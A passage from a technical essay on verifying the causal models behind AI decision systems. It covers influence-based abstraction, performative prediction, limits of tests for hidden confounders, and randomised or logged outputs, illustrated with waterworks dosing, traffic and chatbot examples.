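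Suppose there are 100 locations and 10 battery levels, which the satellite can read exactly. After five steps, the full model has 6.4 billion states and the small one has 700. But calculating the probability that a plan will arrive still requires working through 32 million combinations of battery level and satellite history.

Leaving variables out can even make a model larger, because the model may have to include more of the past to make up for them. In another of their examples, two robots search a house for a lost object. With ten rooms, one robot's model with variables left out has 320 billion states after four steps, compared with 82 billion for the full model, unless the modeller exploits special features of the problem, such as an object that stays where it is.

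Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, describe the exact calculation as intractable in general. The number of possible histories usually grows exponentially with time, and each may need a difficult calculation of its own. They therefore study what happens when a learned approximation $\hat I$ replaces the true influence. Over $h$ steps, the policy that is best in the approximate model falls short of the truly best one by at most

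$$2h^2\,|R|\,\max_{t,\,d_t} \sum_{u_t} \bigl|I(u_t \mid d_t) - \hat I(u_t \mid d_t)\bigr|,$$

where $|R|$ is the largest possible size of the reward in one step.

The bound is loose. Suppose there are 20 steps, each with a penalty of up to 1, and the predicted probability of a car is never wrong by more than one percentage point. The sum is then at most 0.02 and the bound is $2 \times 400 \times 0.02 = 16$, while the total penalty cannot exceed 20. The maximum also covers every possible history, however rare, whereas training a neural network reduces its average error. Congeduti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the bound for large problems. They instead propose estimates based on test data, which correlated well with the actual loss in their experiments. Such estimates can help a developer choose between predictors, but they do not give a verifier a guarantee.

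A verifier also needs to know how wrong the predicted harm could be for the policy the system will follow. Each step can add at most one percentage point of error to the probability of any event, so over 20 steps the probability of a blocked fire station could be wrong by up to 20 points. To keep the total error within one point, the prediction at each step would have to be accurate to 0.05 points.

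Choosing a good policy takes much less accuracy. Suau and colleagues also trained controllers with a simulator in which cars arrived with a constant probability of 10%, whatever had happened before. The simulator's predictions were clearly worse than the neural network's, but the controllers performed as well at one junction and about as well at another. Controllers trained with a constant probability of 50% did worse. A model that represents its surroundings poorly can lead to the right actions and still be unfit for certifying a level of harm.

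### What the other agents are assumed to do

The most important assumption behind influence-based abstraction is that all the other agents follow fixed policies. A policy here is a rule that can depend on everything an agent has seen and done, so Oliehoek and colleagues allow the other agents to be learning algorithms, as long as the rule by which they learn is fixed and known. For example, the method can in principle handle a neighbouring traffic light that adapts to the queues it observes.

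The assumption fails if the rule changes. Engineers might retune the neighbouring lights after seeing what the new controller does, or a navigation app might send more drivers through the junction because delays there have fallen. Both are examples of the Lucas critique. If such a change raised the probability of a car under a green light from 60% to 80%, the junction table's probabilities of a car would all be out of date, including the average, which would rise from 35% to 45%.

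The modeller could try to include the engineers and the app as agents with fixed rules. The influence would then have to depend on a much longer history, and someone would have to know how the engineers respond to controllers they have never seen. The households' rule for giving up their water filters raises the same difficulty, because it cannot be inferred from the operators' log.

### When deployment changes the data

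Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), this happens whenever a prediction concerns people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also includes attackers who alter their inputs to change a model's output.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the framework. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of a model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data once somebody has deployed it. In causal terms, this is the distribution after an intervention that sets the model to $\theta$. The expected loss of a model $\theta'$ on data that a model $\theta$ has produced is

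$$R(\theta, \theta') = E_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z; \theta'),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how badly a model does on a data point $Z$. They define two properties:

- $\theta$ is performatively stable if no $\theta'$ makes $R(\theta,\theta')$ smaller than $R(\theta,\theta)$, so retraining on the data it produces would not change it;
- $\theta$ is performatively optimal if no $\theta'$ makes $R(\theta',\theta')$ smaller than $R(\theta,\theta)$, so no other model would do better on the data that it would itself produce.

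One of their examples, a biased coin, can be restated as a problem about loans. A lender divides applicants for very risky loans into two groups of equal size. If it predicted a 50% risk of default for everyone, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default. But the lender charges more interest where it predicts more risk, so each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% adds a quarter of a point to the default rate, and each point below subtracts the same amount.

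Suppose the lender predicts a 70% default rate for the riskier group. Defaults rise to 75%, so it retrains and predicts 75%, and then 76.25% default. Retraining converges to 76.7%, where the prediction matches the actual rate. This model is stable, and its average squared error is 0.179.

The performatively optimal model instead predicts 90% for the riskier group, of whom 80% then default. Its predictions are wrong by ten points, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.170, because exaggerating the risk makes the outcomes more predictable. Applicants in the riskier group are worse off, since 80% of them default instead of 76.7%, although fewer default in the safer group. Minimising prediction error can therefore favour a model that causes the harm it predicts, so a developer who cares about harm has to include it in the loss.

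Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close to each other. But people can react abruptly to a model, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the worst possible model.

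### Stable, well calibrated and harmful

Retraining can lead a system to a bad policy, as the example of households with water filters shows. Suppose the system starts by using the high dose only on rainy days. Households keep their filters, and illness follows 3.5% of days. The system also tries the other dose on a few random days to estimate each dose's effect in each kind of weather. It retrains regularly to minimise illness. If most households stop filtering, the high dose still halves the risk.

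| Policy that produced the data | Predicted illness, high dose every day | Predicted illness, high dose only in rain |
|---|---|---|
| High dose only in rain | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| High dose every day | 5.5% | 6.5% |

Based on the first row, the system switches to the high dose every day, and illness rises to 5.5% once most households have put their filters away. After retraining, the model predicts this correctly. It also predicts that returning to the old policy would raise illness to 6.5%, so the system keeps using the high dose. The new policy is stable and the forecasts are well calibrated, but the city has two more days of illness in every hundred than before.

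The mistake is to compare the policies along a row of the table, where the households' habits are the same for both. Their lasting results, 3.5% and 5.5%, are on the diagonal. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) similarly distinguishes stability, which is assessed on data the model has already produced, from optimality, which requires a comparison with data that another model would have produced.

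If the system went back to its old policy, the prediction that illness follows 6.5% of days would be correct until households started filtering again. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, so their framework does not describe this delay. A city that tried out several policies for a month each could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

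In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that if predictions affect only the outcome and not the facts they are based on, a forecaster can always learn to make calibrated predictions efficiently, even if outcomes respond abruptly to them. The forecaster adjusts the forecasts as results come in, using an algorithm that works even against an adversary, and then chooses at random among the prediction rules used along the way.

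But Perdomo also proves that calibrated predictions can be as bad as possible by the standard of performative risk, the loss $R(\theta,\theta)$ on the data that a model itself produces. For example, suppose savers trust a forecaster so much that a bank fails with whatever probability the forecaster announces. Every forecast is then calibrated, but a forecast of 50% has the largest possible squared error, while forecasts of 0% and 100% have none. Those two forecasts are equally good by the usual measures of accuracy, even though the bank survives after the first and fails after the second.

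*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that harm a group of patients when doctors use them to choose treatments, but still distinguish well between patients with good and bad outcomes. For example, doctors may withhold a treatment from patients with a poor prognosis who would have benefited from it. When those patients die, the prognosis seems to have been correct. The paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions. Using such a model has not changed the outcomes, so if a model does improve treatment, some of its original predictions should turn out wrong.

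This limits what a runtime monitor can detect. At the waterworks, a monitor that compared the illness rate with the original forecast of 3.0% would eventually raise an alarm. If the system retrained first, the forecast would be 5.5% and the monitor would raise no alarm. To detect the problem, the monitor would have to compare the illness rate with the 4% limit or with the rate under the previous policy.

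## Testing recorded data for what the model left out

A monitor can raise an alarm only after a model has gone wrong, so it would be better to find out beforehand, from existing records, whether the model leaves out a variable such as rain. If the records contain only the dose and illness, no test can show this, because models with and without a hidden common cause fit them equally well.

Such a log puts only loose limits on the effect of the dose. The operators chose the high dose on half of all days, and 2.1% of all days had both a high dose and illness. The log does not show what a high dose would have done on the other half. A constant high dose could therefore lead to illness on anywhere from 2.1% of all days, if it made nobody ill on those other days, to 52.1%, if it made people ill on every one of them. The same reasoning gives 1.8% to 51.8% for a constant low dose. Compared with the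 low dose, the high dose could lower the share of days with illness by almost 50 percentage points or raise it by just over 50, and more records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, give a linear version. Let $X$ be the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, $Y$ a later measure of disease, and $Z$ everything that influences both:

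$$X = aZ + e_X, \qquad Y = bX + cZ + e_Y.$$

With each variable scaled to a variance of 1, the correlation between smoking and disease is $b + ac$. Any effect $b$ fits the observed correlation, because the product $ac$ can equal the difference between that correlation and $b$.

With more variables in the log, a model can have implications that are testable against the records. Suppose the crew rota at the waterworks does not depend on the weather. If crews affected illness only through the dose, and nothing hidden influenced both dose and illness, illness would be independent of the crew on duty once the dose was known. With rain missing from the log, this independence fails. Illness follows 4.2% of high doses from a crew with the usual habits, but 4.7% of those from a cautious crew that doses high on only 60% of rainy days and 5% of dry ones. The rate is higher for the cautious crew because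 its high doses are more likely to fall on rainy days. Many tests for hidden causes check a conditional independence of this kind.

### Why conditional independence is hard to test

Ordinary independence is easy to test. To check whether dose and illness are related, an analyst can shuffle the doses among the days many times and count how often a shuffled log shows a relation as strong as the real one. To test independence given rain, the analyst shuffles doses only among days with the same weather. This works if the log records the weather as "rainy" or "dry", but not if it records rainfall as a continuous measurement, because no two days have the same value. Grouping days with similar rainfall can cause false alarms, because the wetter days within a group may have both more high doses and more illness, which makes the dose look relevant even if it isn't.

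No cleverer method avoids the problem entirely. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, consider the hypothesis that $X$ and $Y$ are independent given a continuous variable $Z$. Let $\mathcal{P}_0$ be the set of all distributions for which this is true, and $\alpha$ the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. They prove that for any test and any sample size,

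$$\text{if } P(\text{reject}) \le \alpha \text{ for every } P \in \mathcal{P}_0, \quad \text{then } Q(\text{reject}) \le \alpha \text{ for every } Q \notin \mathcal{P}_0.$$

A test that keeps false alarms to 5% in all circumstances therefore detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the dependence is. It does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting the hypothesis at random 5% of the time.

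The reason is that whether two variables are independent given $Z$ can depend on very fine detail in $Z$. Suppose that in one city illness depends on the dose even when the rainfall, $Z$, is known. Suppose a second city has the same rainfall figures to ten decimal places, but the later digits happen to encode the day's dose. Anyone who knew the exact rainfall there would also know the dose, so the dose would add no information about illness and the hypothesis of independence would be true. No log of realistic size could distinguish the two cities. A test that rarely raises a false alarm in the second city must therefore rarely detect the dependence in the first.

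The second city is implausible, but the analyst has to rule it out by assumption, such as that illness and dosing change smoothly with rainfall. Shah and Peters propose a test that makes the assumption easier to judge. The analyst predicts dose and illness separately from rainfall, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. In large samples, the test gives false alarms at the intended rate if both predictions improve fast enough as data accumulate. It can still miss a real dependence, for example if a higher dose raises the risk of illness in light rain and lowers it by the same amount in heavy rain.

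*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) traces many false alarms in popular tests to errors in predicting the variables from $Z$. If both predictions capture the influence of rainfall imperfectly, some of that influence remains in both sets of errors, and the test wrongly indicates a direct link. The paper points out that hidden detail does not seem to explain why these tests fail so often on real data.

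Shah and Peters note, however, that conditional independence is testable if the distribution of $X$ given $Z$ is known. Developers of an AI system may know this distribution if $X$ is the system's output and the system samples it with recorded probabilities.

### Effects that cancel

Even perfect knowledge of all the independences in the data can mislead. Suppose the operators had chosen the high dose on 75% of rainy days and 25% of dry ones, instead of 80% and 20%. Rainy days would make up three quarters of the high-dose days and one quarter of the low-dose days, so the illness rates would be

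$$0.75 \times 5\% + 0.25 \times 1\% = 4\% \text{ after a high dose}, \qquad 0.25 \times 10\% + 0.75 \times 2\% = 4\% \text{ after a low dose}.$$

The dose would look irrelevant, although the high dose still halves the risk of illness in either weather. The operators' habit of using it on dangerous days exactly offsets its benefit. The same thing happens in the smoking example if $b = 0.72$, $a = 0.9$ and $c = -0.8$.

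An analyst who assumed faithfulness, which rules out such cancellations, would wrongly conclude from the two rates of 4% that the dose has no effect. Meek proved that exact cancellation has probability zero if the parameters come from a smooth distribution. But people often design systems to make effects cancel. A good thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel in cold weather and keeps the house at 20 degrees, so the records show no relation between fuel and indoor temperature. An AI system that holds an outcome steady could produce the same kind of record.

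Near-cancellation is a more common problem. In the operators' actual log, the figures were 4.2% and 3.6%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time, so a standard test would not reject independence. A search algorithm such as FCI would then delete the edge between dose and illness.

More data would eventually correct this mistake, but nobody can say in advance how much more. If the operators had dosed high on 76% of rainy days and 24% of dry ones, the illness rates would be 4.04% on high-dose days and 3.92% on low-dose days. An analyst would need about 2,300 years of daily records for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. At 75.1% and 24.9%, it would take roughly a hundred times longer, although the true effect of the dose is the same in all these cases.

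Robins and colleagues turn this into a theorem. A test is pointwise consistent if, in each state of the world, its probability of a wrong conclusion shrinks to zero as data accumulate. It is uniformly consistent if one sample size is enough to make that probability as small as required in every state, leaving aside effects smaller than a chosen size. They prove that when there may be a hidden common cause, and assuming faithfulness, tests for the absence of an effect can be pointwise consistent but not uniformly consistent. Useful confidence intervals for the effect do not exist either. A verifier therefore cannot say how many days of data would bring the probability of error below 5%. Randomising the dose removes this obstacle.

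Spirtes and Zhang (2014) responded to the theorem, which concerns Spirtes's search methods, by strengthening the faithfulness assumption. In *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, they require, roughly, that when three variables are all directly connected, a strong direct effect must leave a correspondingly strong dependence in the data. This rules out near-cancellations as well as exact ones. But someone has to choose how close to exact a cancellation can be before it is ruled out, and a thermostat would violate the assumption whatever limit they chose.

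### What other assumptions make visible

Some hidden causes leave traces other than a missing independence, but each kind of trace depends on a further assumption.

One kind is an inequality. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, mention a set of inequalities that Pearl published in 1995. For the waterworks, one of them says

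$$P(\text{high dose, illness} \mid \text{crew 1}) + P(\text{high dose, no illness} \mid \text{crew 2}) \le 1.$$

The inequality must hold if the rota is unrelated to anything else that affects illness and the crews affect illness only through the dose. On any given day, a high dose either would or would not make people ill, so the two probabilities cover separate groups of days and can't add up to more than 100%. If both crews always used the high dose and illness followed on 8% of days under crew 1 and 3% under crew 2, the sum would be 8% plus 97%, or 105%, so something else must link the crews to illness. But if both crews used the high dose on only 80% of days, with the same illness rates after it, the sum would be 84% and the data would pass the check. Inequalities like this have little power when harm is rare.

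*Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) derives a different inequality by assuming that a cause affects its outcome in only one direction. Smoking raises cholesterol, and both contribute to heart disease. Suppose smoking never protects the heart, and the records include every common cause of smoking and heart disease. Then, among people with the same cholesterol level and the same values of those common causes, heart disease should be at least as frequent in smokers as in non-smokers. If it is less frequent, something unrecorded must influence both cholesterol and heart disease. Non-smokers with high cholesterol are more likely to have that unrecorded cause, which can make smoking look protective.

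Hidden causes can also violate Verma constraints, which are equalities other than independences. The waterworks with two gauges gave an example. If the operators relied only on the gauges, the illness rate after each dose, averaged over the readings, must be the same for both gauges. Suppose the waterworks switches between the gauges at random, and the new gauge is right about the rain on 90% of days and the old one on 70%.

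| How the operators chose the dose | Gauge | Average for high dose | Average for low dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the gauge alone | Either | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| By looking out of the window | New | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| By looking out of the window | Old | 4.1% | 3.9% |

If the averages disagree, the operators had other information about the weather, provided that the choice of gauge affects illness only through the dose. If the two gauges were equally accurate, the averages would agree even if the operators ignored both and judged the weather by looking out of the window.

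The shape of random variation can help as well. Take the chlorine by-products again, with 2 micrograms for each extra milligram of chlorine. On half of all days the river carries more organic matter, which adds another 3 micrograms and leads the operators to add a milligram of chlorine. Independently, the pump delivers one extra milligram on half of all days. The log shows only the total extra dose and the by-product:

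| Extra chlorine | Extra by-product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 0 µg | 0 µg |
| 1 mg | 2 µg or 5 µg, equally often | 3.5 µg |
| 2 mg | 7 µg | 7 µg |

A regression gives a slope of 3.5 instead of 2. Least squares always makes the errors uncorrelated with the dose, but here they are not independent of it, because the predictions are exact for 0 and 2 milligrams and wrong by 1.5 micrograms for 1 milligram.

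Schultheiss and Bühlmann base a test on this idea in *Assessing the Overall and Partial Causal Well-Specification of Nonlinear Additive Noise Models* (2024). They assume that unrecorded influences add to the effect of the recorded ones, and check whether the errors are independent of the inputs. If the check fails, they look for individual inputs whose effects can still be trusted. A failure does not prove a hidden common cause, because the effects may not be additive. If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the check always passes, however strong the hidden cause is.

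### Using data from several places

Records from two cities can sometimes remove the influence of a hidden cause. Call the variance of the extra dose in the by-product example $v$, and its covariance with the by-product $k$. In the city just described, $v$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 1.75. Suppose a second city differs only in having a less steady pump, which raises $v$ to 1 and $k$ to 2.75. A regression there gives a slope of 2.75, also wrong, but the ratio of the differences is

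$$\frac{2.75 - 1.75}{1 - 0.5} = 2,$$

which is the true effect. Organic matter contributes equally to both covariances, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

This works only if the pump is what differs. If the amount of organic matter varied more in the second city and the pumps were the same, the ratio would be 5. Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025) analyse linear systems of this kind in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*. If the analyst knows that only one of these two sources of variation has changed, but not which one, the data narrow the effect to two candidates. If both have changed, the data do not determine the effect.

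De Bartolomeis, Kostin and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments*, allow some variables to be hidden as long as the records include every direct cause of the treatment or every direct cause of the outcome. The variable whose direct causes are all recorded must also have the same average response to them in every environment. The analyst still has to know that none of those causes is missing.

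Karlsson and Krijthe use many places to test for hidden common causes instead of correcting for them. They assume that the way people choose treatments and the way treatments work vary independently from place to place. A hidden common cause can make the two appear to vary together. Suppose the operators in three cities share the same dosing habits but have different amounts of rain:

| Rainy days | Days with a high dose | Illness after high dose | Illness after low dose |
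|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 68% | 4.8% | 6.0% |

In cities that use the high dose more often, illness is more common after either dose. If the logs included rain, this pattern would disappear, because the operators' habits and the risks in each kind of weather are the same everywhere.

The test has three steps:

1. In each place, fit one regression that predicts the treatment from the recorded background variables, and another that predicts the outcome from the treatment and those variables.
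2. Calculate the covariance, across places, between every coefficient $\omega_i$ in the first regression and every coefficient $\gamma_j$ in the second, and combine them into $T = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \text{cov}(\omega_i,\gamma_j)^2}$.
3. Resample the data 1,000 times, refit the regressions, and shuffle the treatment coefficients among the places. Reject the assumptions if the original $T$ is larger than 95% of the shuffled values.

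Resampling is necessary because the coefficients are only estimates. Without it, the test gives too many false alarms.

In simulations with a hidden common cause, Karlsson and Krijthe found that adding places increased the test's power faster than adding more data from each place. With few places, they got better results from a simpler test that checks whether the outcome has the same probabilities in every place, given the treatment and background variables. But the simpler test also wrongly detected hidden common causes when places differed for other reasons, such as one city having an older population.

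They also used records of twin births in the United States from 1989 to 1991, treating each state as a separate place. They generated treatments and outcomes from five of the recorded variables, then hid some of those variables from the test. Their test detected the omission more often than the two rival methods did, and when all five variables were visible, it falsely reported an omission less than 5% of the time.

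The regressions must have the right form. When the true relationship was quadratic and the test fitted straight lines, false alarms became more frequent. Fitting more flexible curves fixed this but reduced the test's power. The test also needs either the choice of treatment or the hidden variable to vary between places.

Karlsson and Krijthe call their method "not a silver bullet", because a rejection may mean only that the independence assumption is wrong. That assumption is likely to be wrong for AI systems. If developers tune a dosing system separately for each city, it will probably use the high dose more often where the water is more dangerous. This correlation violates the assumption even if the log in every city is complete.

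### Checking whether a state is complete

Models for sequential decisions usually assume the Markov property, which means that the past doesn't help predict what comes next once the present state and action are known. If the past does help, the state leaves out something that persists.

*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) uses two predictions to test whether recorded data have the Markov property. One predicts the next state from the present state and action, and the other predicts the previous state and action from the same information. If the Markov property holds, the errors of the two predictions are uncorrelated, even after arbitrary transformations of the variables. The test measures the correlation for many random transformations and time gaps, then compares the largest with what chance would produce. It tolerates some error in the machine-learning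 models used for prediction because, when the property holds, the correlation is zero if either prediction is right.

If the test rejects the Markov property, the analyst adds the previous step to the state and tests again. In simulations and on mobile-health data, policies based on states chosen this way did best in almost all cases. If the test keeps rejecting no matter how many steps the state includes, Shi and colleagues suspect a hidden state, because under faithfulness no finite stretch of history can fully replace a hidden state.

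With limited data, an analyst can mistake a hidden state for dependence on only the last few steps. At the road junction, a neighbouring traffic light that is missing from the model makes cars arrive in bunches. After a car arrives, the probability of another in the next step is 48% if a car also arrived in the step before and 44% if not. About 32 hours of observation would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and an analyst who detected it would include two steps in the state. After two cars in a row, the probability of a third is 48.5% if a car also arrived in the step before them and 47.8% if not. Detecting this smaller difference would take about 98 days, so an analyst with a month of data would probably stop at two steps and conclude that the state was complete.

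The test assumes that the process is stationary and that a fixed policy chose the actions using only the present state, so it does not suit the log of a system that was still learning. It also cannot detect a hidden cause whose values are independent from one step to the next. If rain on one day does not help predict rain on the next, the operators' log of dose and illness has the Markov property, even though rain confounds the relation between dose and illness every day.

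Adedayo (2026), in *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery*, applies a similar idea to causal graphs. An algorithm infers which variables influence which others one step later, accounting first for one past step and then for up to seven. If one step captures all the relevant history, adding earlier steps should not change the graph. In simulations with ten variables, the graph never changed when the model was complete. When a persistent hidden variable drove several others, the graph changed in all ten runs with one version of the algorithm and in eight of ten with another.

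Adedayo also tried the method on recordings of neurons in four zebrafish larvae. Taking a second past step into account removed between 8% and 27% of the connections. This could be a sign of hidden memory, but the changes were no larger than in artificial data from a fitted model with a memory of one step, so the formal test did not reject that model. Other checks showed that the fitted model described the recordings imperfectly, which makes the test result less reassuring. Even a clear rejection would not have identified the cause, since measurement error or a changing process can have the same effect as a hidden variable.

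### What hidden causes do to discovery methods

Many algorithms that infer causal graphs from time series assume causal sufficiency and give no warning when it fails. In *Mask2Cause*, Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026) measured how much this failure reduced the accuracy of their own method, a neural network that learns a graph while learning to forecast. They simulated ten recorded variables and one hidden variable that drove four of them. They scored the method by the probability that it ranks a real connection above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

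In a linear system, the hidden variable reduced the score from 1.00 to about 0.80. The method rated false connections among the four affected variables 10% to 22% higher than other false connections. In a chaotic system based on a simplified model of the atmosphere, the score stayed at 0.98 or above and the hidden variable had almost no effect on those ratings. Muhammad and colleagues suggest that nonlinear dynamics may make the hidden variable's influence less visible between pairs of variables. We can therefore learn little from one benchmark about how well a method will handle hidden causes in another system.

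### How much a passed test is worth

A rejection shows that at least one of the test's assumptions is false, but not necessarily the one about hidden causes. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on the test's power. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 50% chance that a model omits a harmful common cause, and the test raises false alarms 5% of the time.

| Power of the test | Chance of a harmful omission after a pass |
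|---|---|
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 90% | 10% |

Shah and Peters's theorem implies that, without further assumptions, a conditional independence test with a false-positive rate of at most 5% has at most 5% power to detect any dependence. Passing such a test is therefore no evidence of conditional independence.

The team can estimate the test's power by hiding a variable it has recorded and checking whether the test detects the omission, as Karlsson and Krijthe did with the twins. At the waterworks, it could delete the rain column. The result would apply only to omitted variables of similar strength that vary in a similar way. It would not show whether the test could detect the households' water filters, because filtering habits never changed under the old operators.

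## Randomising outputs and controlling what they depend on

Hidden influences on outputs are hard to detect in recorded data, because whoever chose the outputs may have had reasons that the log doesn't contain. The developers of an AI system decide how it chooses its outputs, so they can prevent these influences instead of testing for them afterwards.

### Choosing the output by coin toss

Suppose the waterworks sets each day's dose by tossing a coin. The coin replaces everything that used to determine the dose, so no arrow leads to the dose from rain or from anything else that affects illness. Apart from chance, rainy days make up the same share of high-dose days as of all days. This means that $P(u \mid a) = P(u)$, and the two sums that disagreed for the operators' log become equal:

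$$P(Y \mid a) = \sum_u P(Y \mid a,u)\,P(u \mid a) = \sum_u P(Y \mid a,u)\,P(u) = P(Y \mid do(a)).$$

The recorded illness rates are then 3.0% after a high dose and 6.0% after a low one, even if the log doesn't record rain. In this equation, $u$ can stand for anything settled before the toss, including a cause of illness nobody has thought of. Hidden causes won't be exactly balanced in any one trial, but the imbalance is due to chance alone, so it shrinks as the trial grows and the usual margins of error allow for it.

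Choosing between two outputs with a fair coin gives about half of all cases the worse one. This matters less when developers have no reason to prefer either output. For example, several predictive models may fit past data equally well but disagree about a particular person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) uses such disagreements in a field experiment in selective college admissions to measure how much the decision about an applicant depends on which plausible prediction staff see.

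### Outputs computed from logged inputs

A waterworks that expects the high dose to help most in the rain would not want to toss a fair coin on rainy days. It can keep most of the benefit of randomisation if software computes the dose from only a random number and inputs that the software logs. Every back-door path from dose to illness then begins with an arrow into dose from one of the logged inputs, because the random number has no other connections. That input is not a collider on the path, because the arrow points out of it, so conditioning on it blocks the path. This holds however many hidden causes the inputs share with illness.

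*Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) presents a method for estimating effects. The method relies on the algorithm's output being independent, given the inputs, of how each case would turn out under each possible output. The analyst must know the algorithm well enough to calculate the probability of each output for any input.

The remaining assumption is that the software has no hidden inputs, which engineers can check by inspecting its code, its network connections and its source of random numbers. To rule out hidden causes of the operators' doses, an analyst would have to know what the operators saw, heard and guessed.

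Analysts have to check carefully what the dose depends on, even when the software is meant to randomise it. Suppose the software tosses a fair coin, but an undocumented failsafe sets the high dose whenever a sensor floods, which happens on a fifth of rainy days. The system then chooses the high dose on 60% of rainy days and 50% of dry ones. The recorded illness rates are 3.2% for the high dose and 5.6% for the low dose, instead of the 3.0% and 6.0% that the coin alone would give. The bias is small here because the failsafe makes the dose depend only weakly on rain.

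Logs must also be complete, and those kept by companies that run their own algorithms often are not. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tried to reproduce the results of 663 randomised Facebook advertising experiments from logs alone, using more than 5,000 recorded features for each user. In the experiments, the ads raised early-stage outcomes such as page views by a median of 29%. The better of two statistical methods applied to the logs gave an estimate of 83%. For late-stage outcomes such as purchases, the experiments gave 5% and the logs gave 24%. Gordon and colleagues mainly blame the data rather than the methods. An automated auction decides which ad a user sees, and ad platforms typically do not keep all the inputs to each auction, partly because of the storage cost.

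Positivity must also hold, so the software must give every output a nonzero probability in every situation. If the waterworks starts to log whether its sensor is flooded, the analyst can estimate the effects of both doses on days without flooding. But the failsafe never allows a low dose on flooded days, so the analyst cannot estimate the effect of a low dose on those days from the log.

Many algorithms use no random numbers, so the same inputs always give the same output. Narita and Yata show that such an algorithm still allows comparisons near its thresholds, where a tiny change in the inputs would have changed the output. They applied this to a US government formula that decided which hospitals were eligible for Covid relief funding. A simple regression suggested that each extra million dollars allowed a hospital to take 5.58 more Covid patients. Estimates based only on the comparison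 near the threshold showed no such benefit, though they may not hold for hospitals further from it.

Finally, nobody may act on advance knowledge of the output. Suppose residents learn the next day's dose each evening and boil their water whenever it will be low, which halves their risk. Illness then follows 3.0% of days with either dose, so the dose looks irrelevant in the trial. That result would be correct for a city that always announces its doses, but not for one that keeps them secret.

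### Logging the output that the system did not choose

A chatbot's inputs can include a user's whole history, which makes them hard to adjust for. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose that developers instead log at least one answer that the user could have received but did not, along with its probability relative to that of the answer the user received. The same question could have received a different answer because language models normally choose their words partly at random.

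Suppose half of a chatbot's users ask about homework and half about relationships, and the log does not record the topic. Whatever answer they get, 60% of the homework users and 20% of the relationship users continue the conversation. The chatbot includes facts in 90% of its answers about homework and 10% of those about relationships. In the log, 56% of users continue after a factual answer and 24% after any other, so facts seem to make users much more likely to continue.

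Suppose the system now draws two answers to each question, shows one of them at random and logs both. In 18% of conversations, exactly one of the two answers contains facts. The type of question affects which two answers the system draws but not which one it shows, so within this 18%, users who see the facts are no more likely to be asking about homework than users who don't. In both groups 40% continue, which correctly indicates that facts have no effect.

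For developers who use a language model hosted by another company, generating a second answer roughly doubles the cost. The method measures the effect of factual answers as this chatbot writes them, including the effect of anything else that tends to accompany facts, such as a colder tone. Athey and colleagues argue that this is the relevant effect for a developer deciding whether to steer the same chatbot towards more facts. The effect may differ for another chatbot.

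### Checking a model fitted to logs

A developer with a large log and a small amount of randomised data can check the log against the randomised data. Kocaoglu, Shanmugam and Bareinboim call this comparison a do-see test in *Experimental Design for Learning Causal Graphs with Latent Variables*. If nothing hidden influences both dose and illness, $P(Y \mid a)$ equals $P(Y \mid do(a))$. If something hidden influences both, the two differ except in exceptional cases.

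For the high dose at the waterworks, the test has to distinguish the logged rate of 4.2% from the randomised rate of 3.0%. At the 5% significance level and with 80% power, the number of days needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0291+0.0402)}{0.012^2} \approx 3{,}800.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A city that sets one dose a day would need more than ten years of randomised high doses. Checking the low dose takes only about 1,240 days in each group, because the logged rate of 3.6% is further from the true 6.0%.

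Finding out which dose is better takes less time than showing that the log is wrong about the high dose. Distinguishing 3.0% from 6.0% requires about 750 days with each dose, a total of 1,500 days. A cautious waterworks might prefer to use the low dose on only 1% of days, chosen at random. That design would still satisfy positivity, but the comparison would take about 49,000 days.

A longer log reduces the amount of randomised data needed. If the waterworks uses all 5,000 of its logged high-dose days, it needs about 2,800 randomised ones instead of 3,800. But even with an unlimited log, it would need about 1,600.

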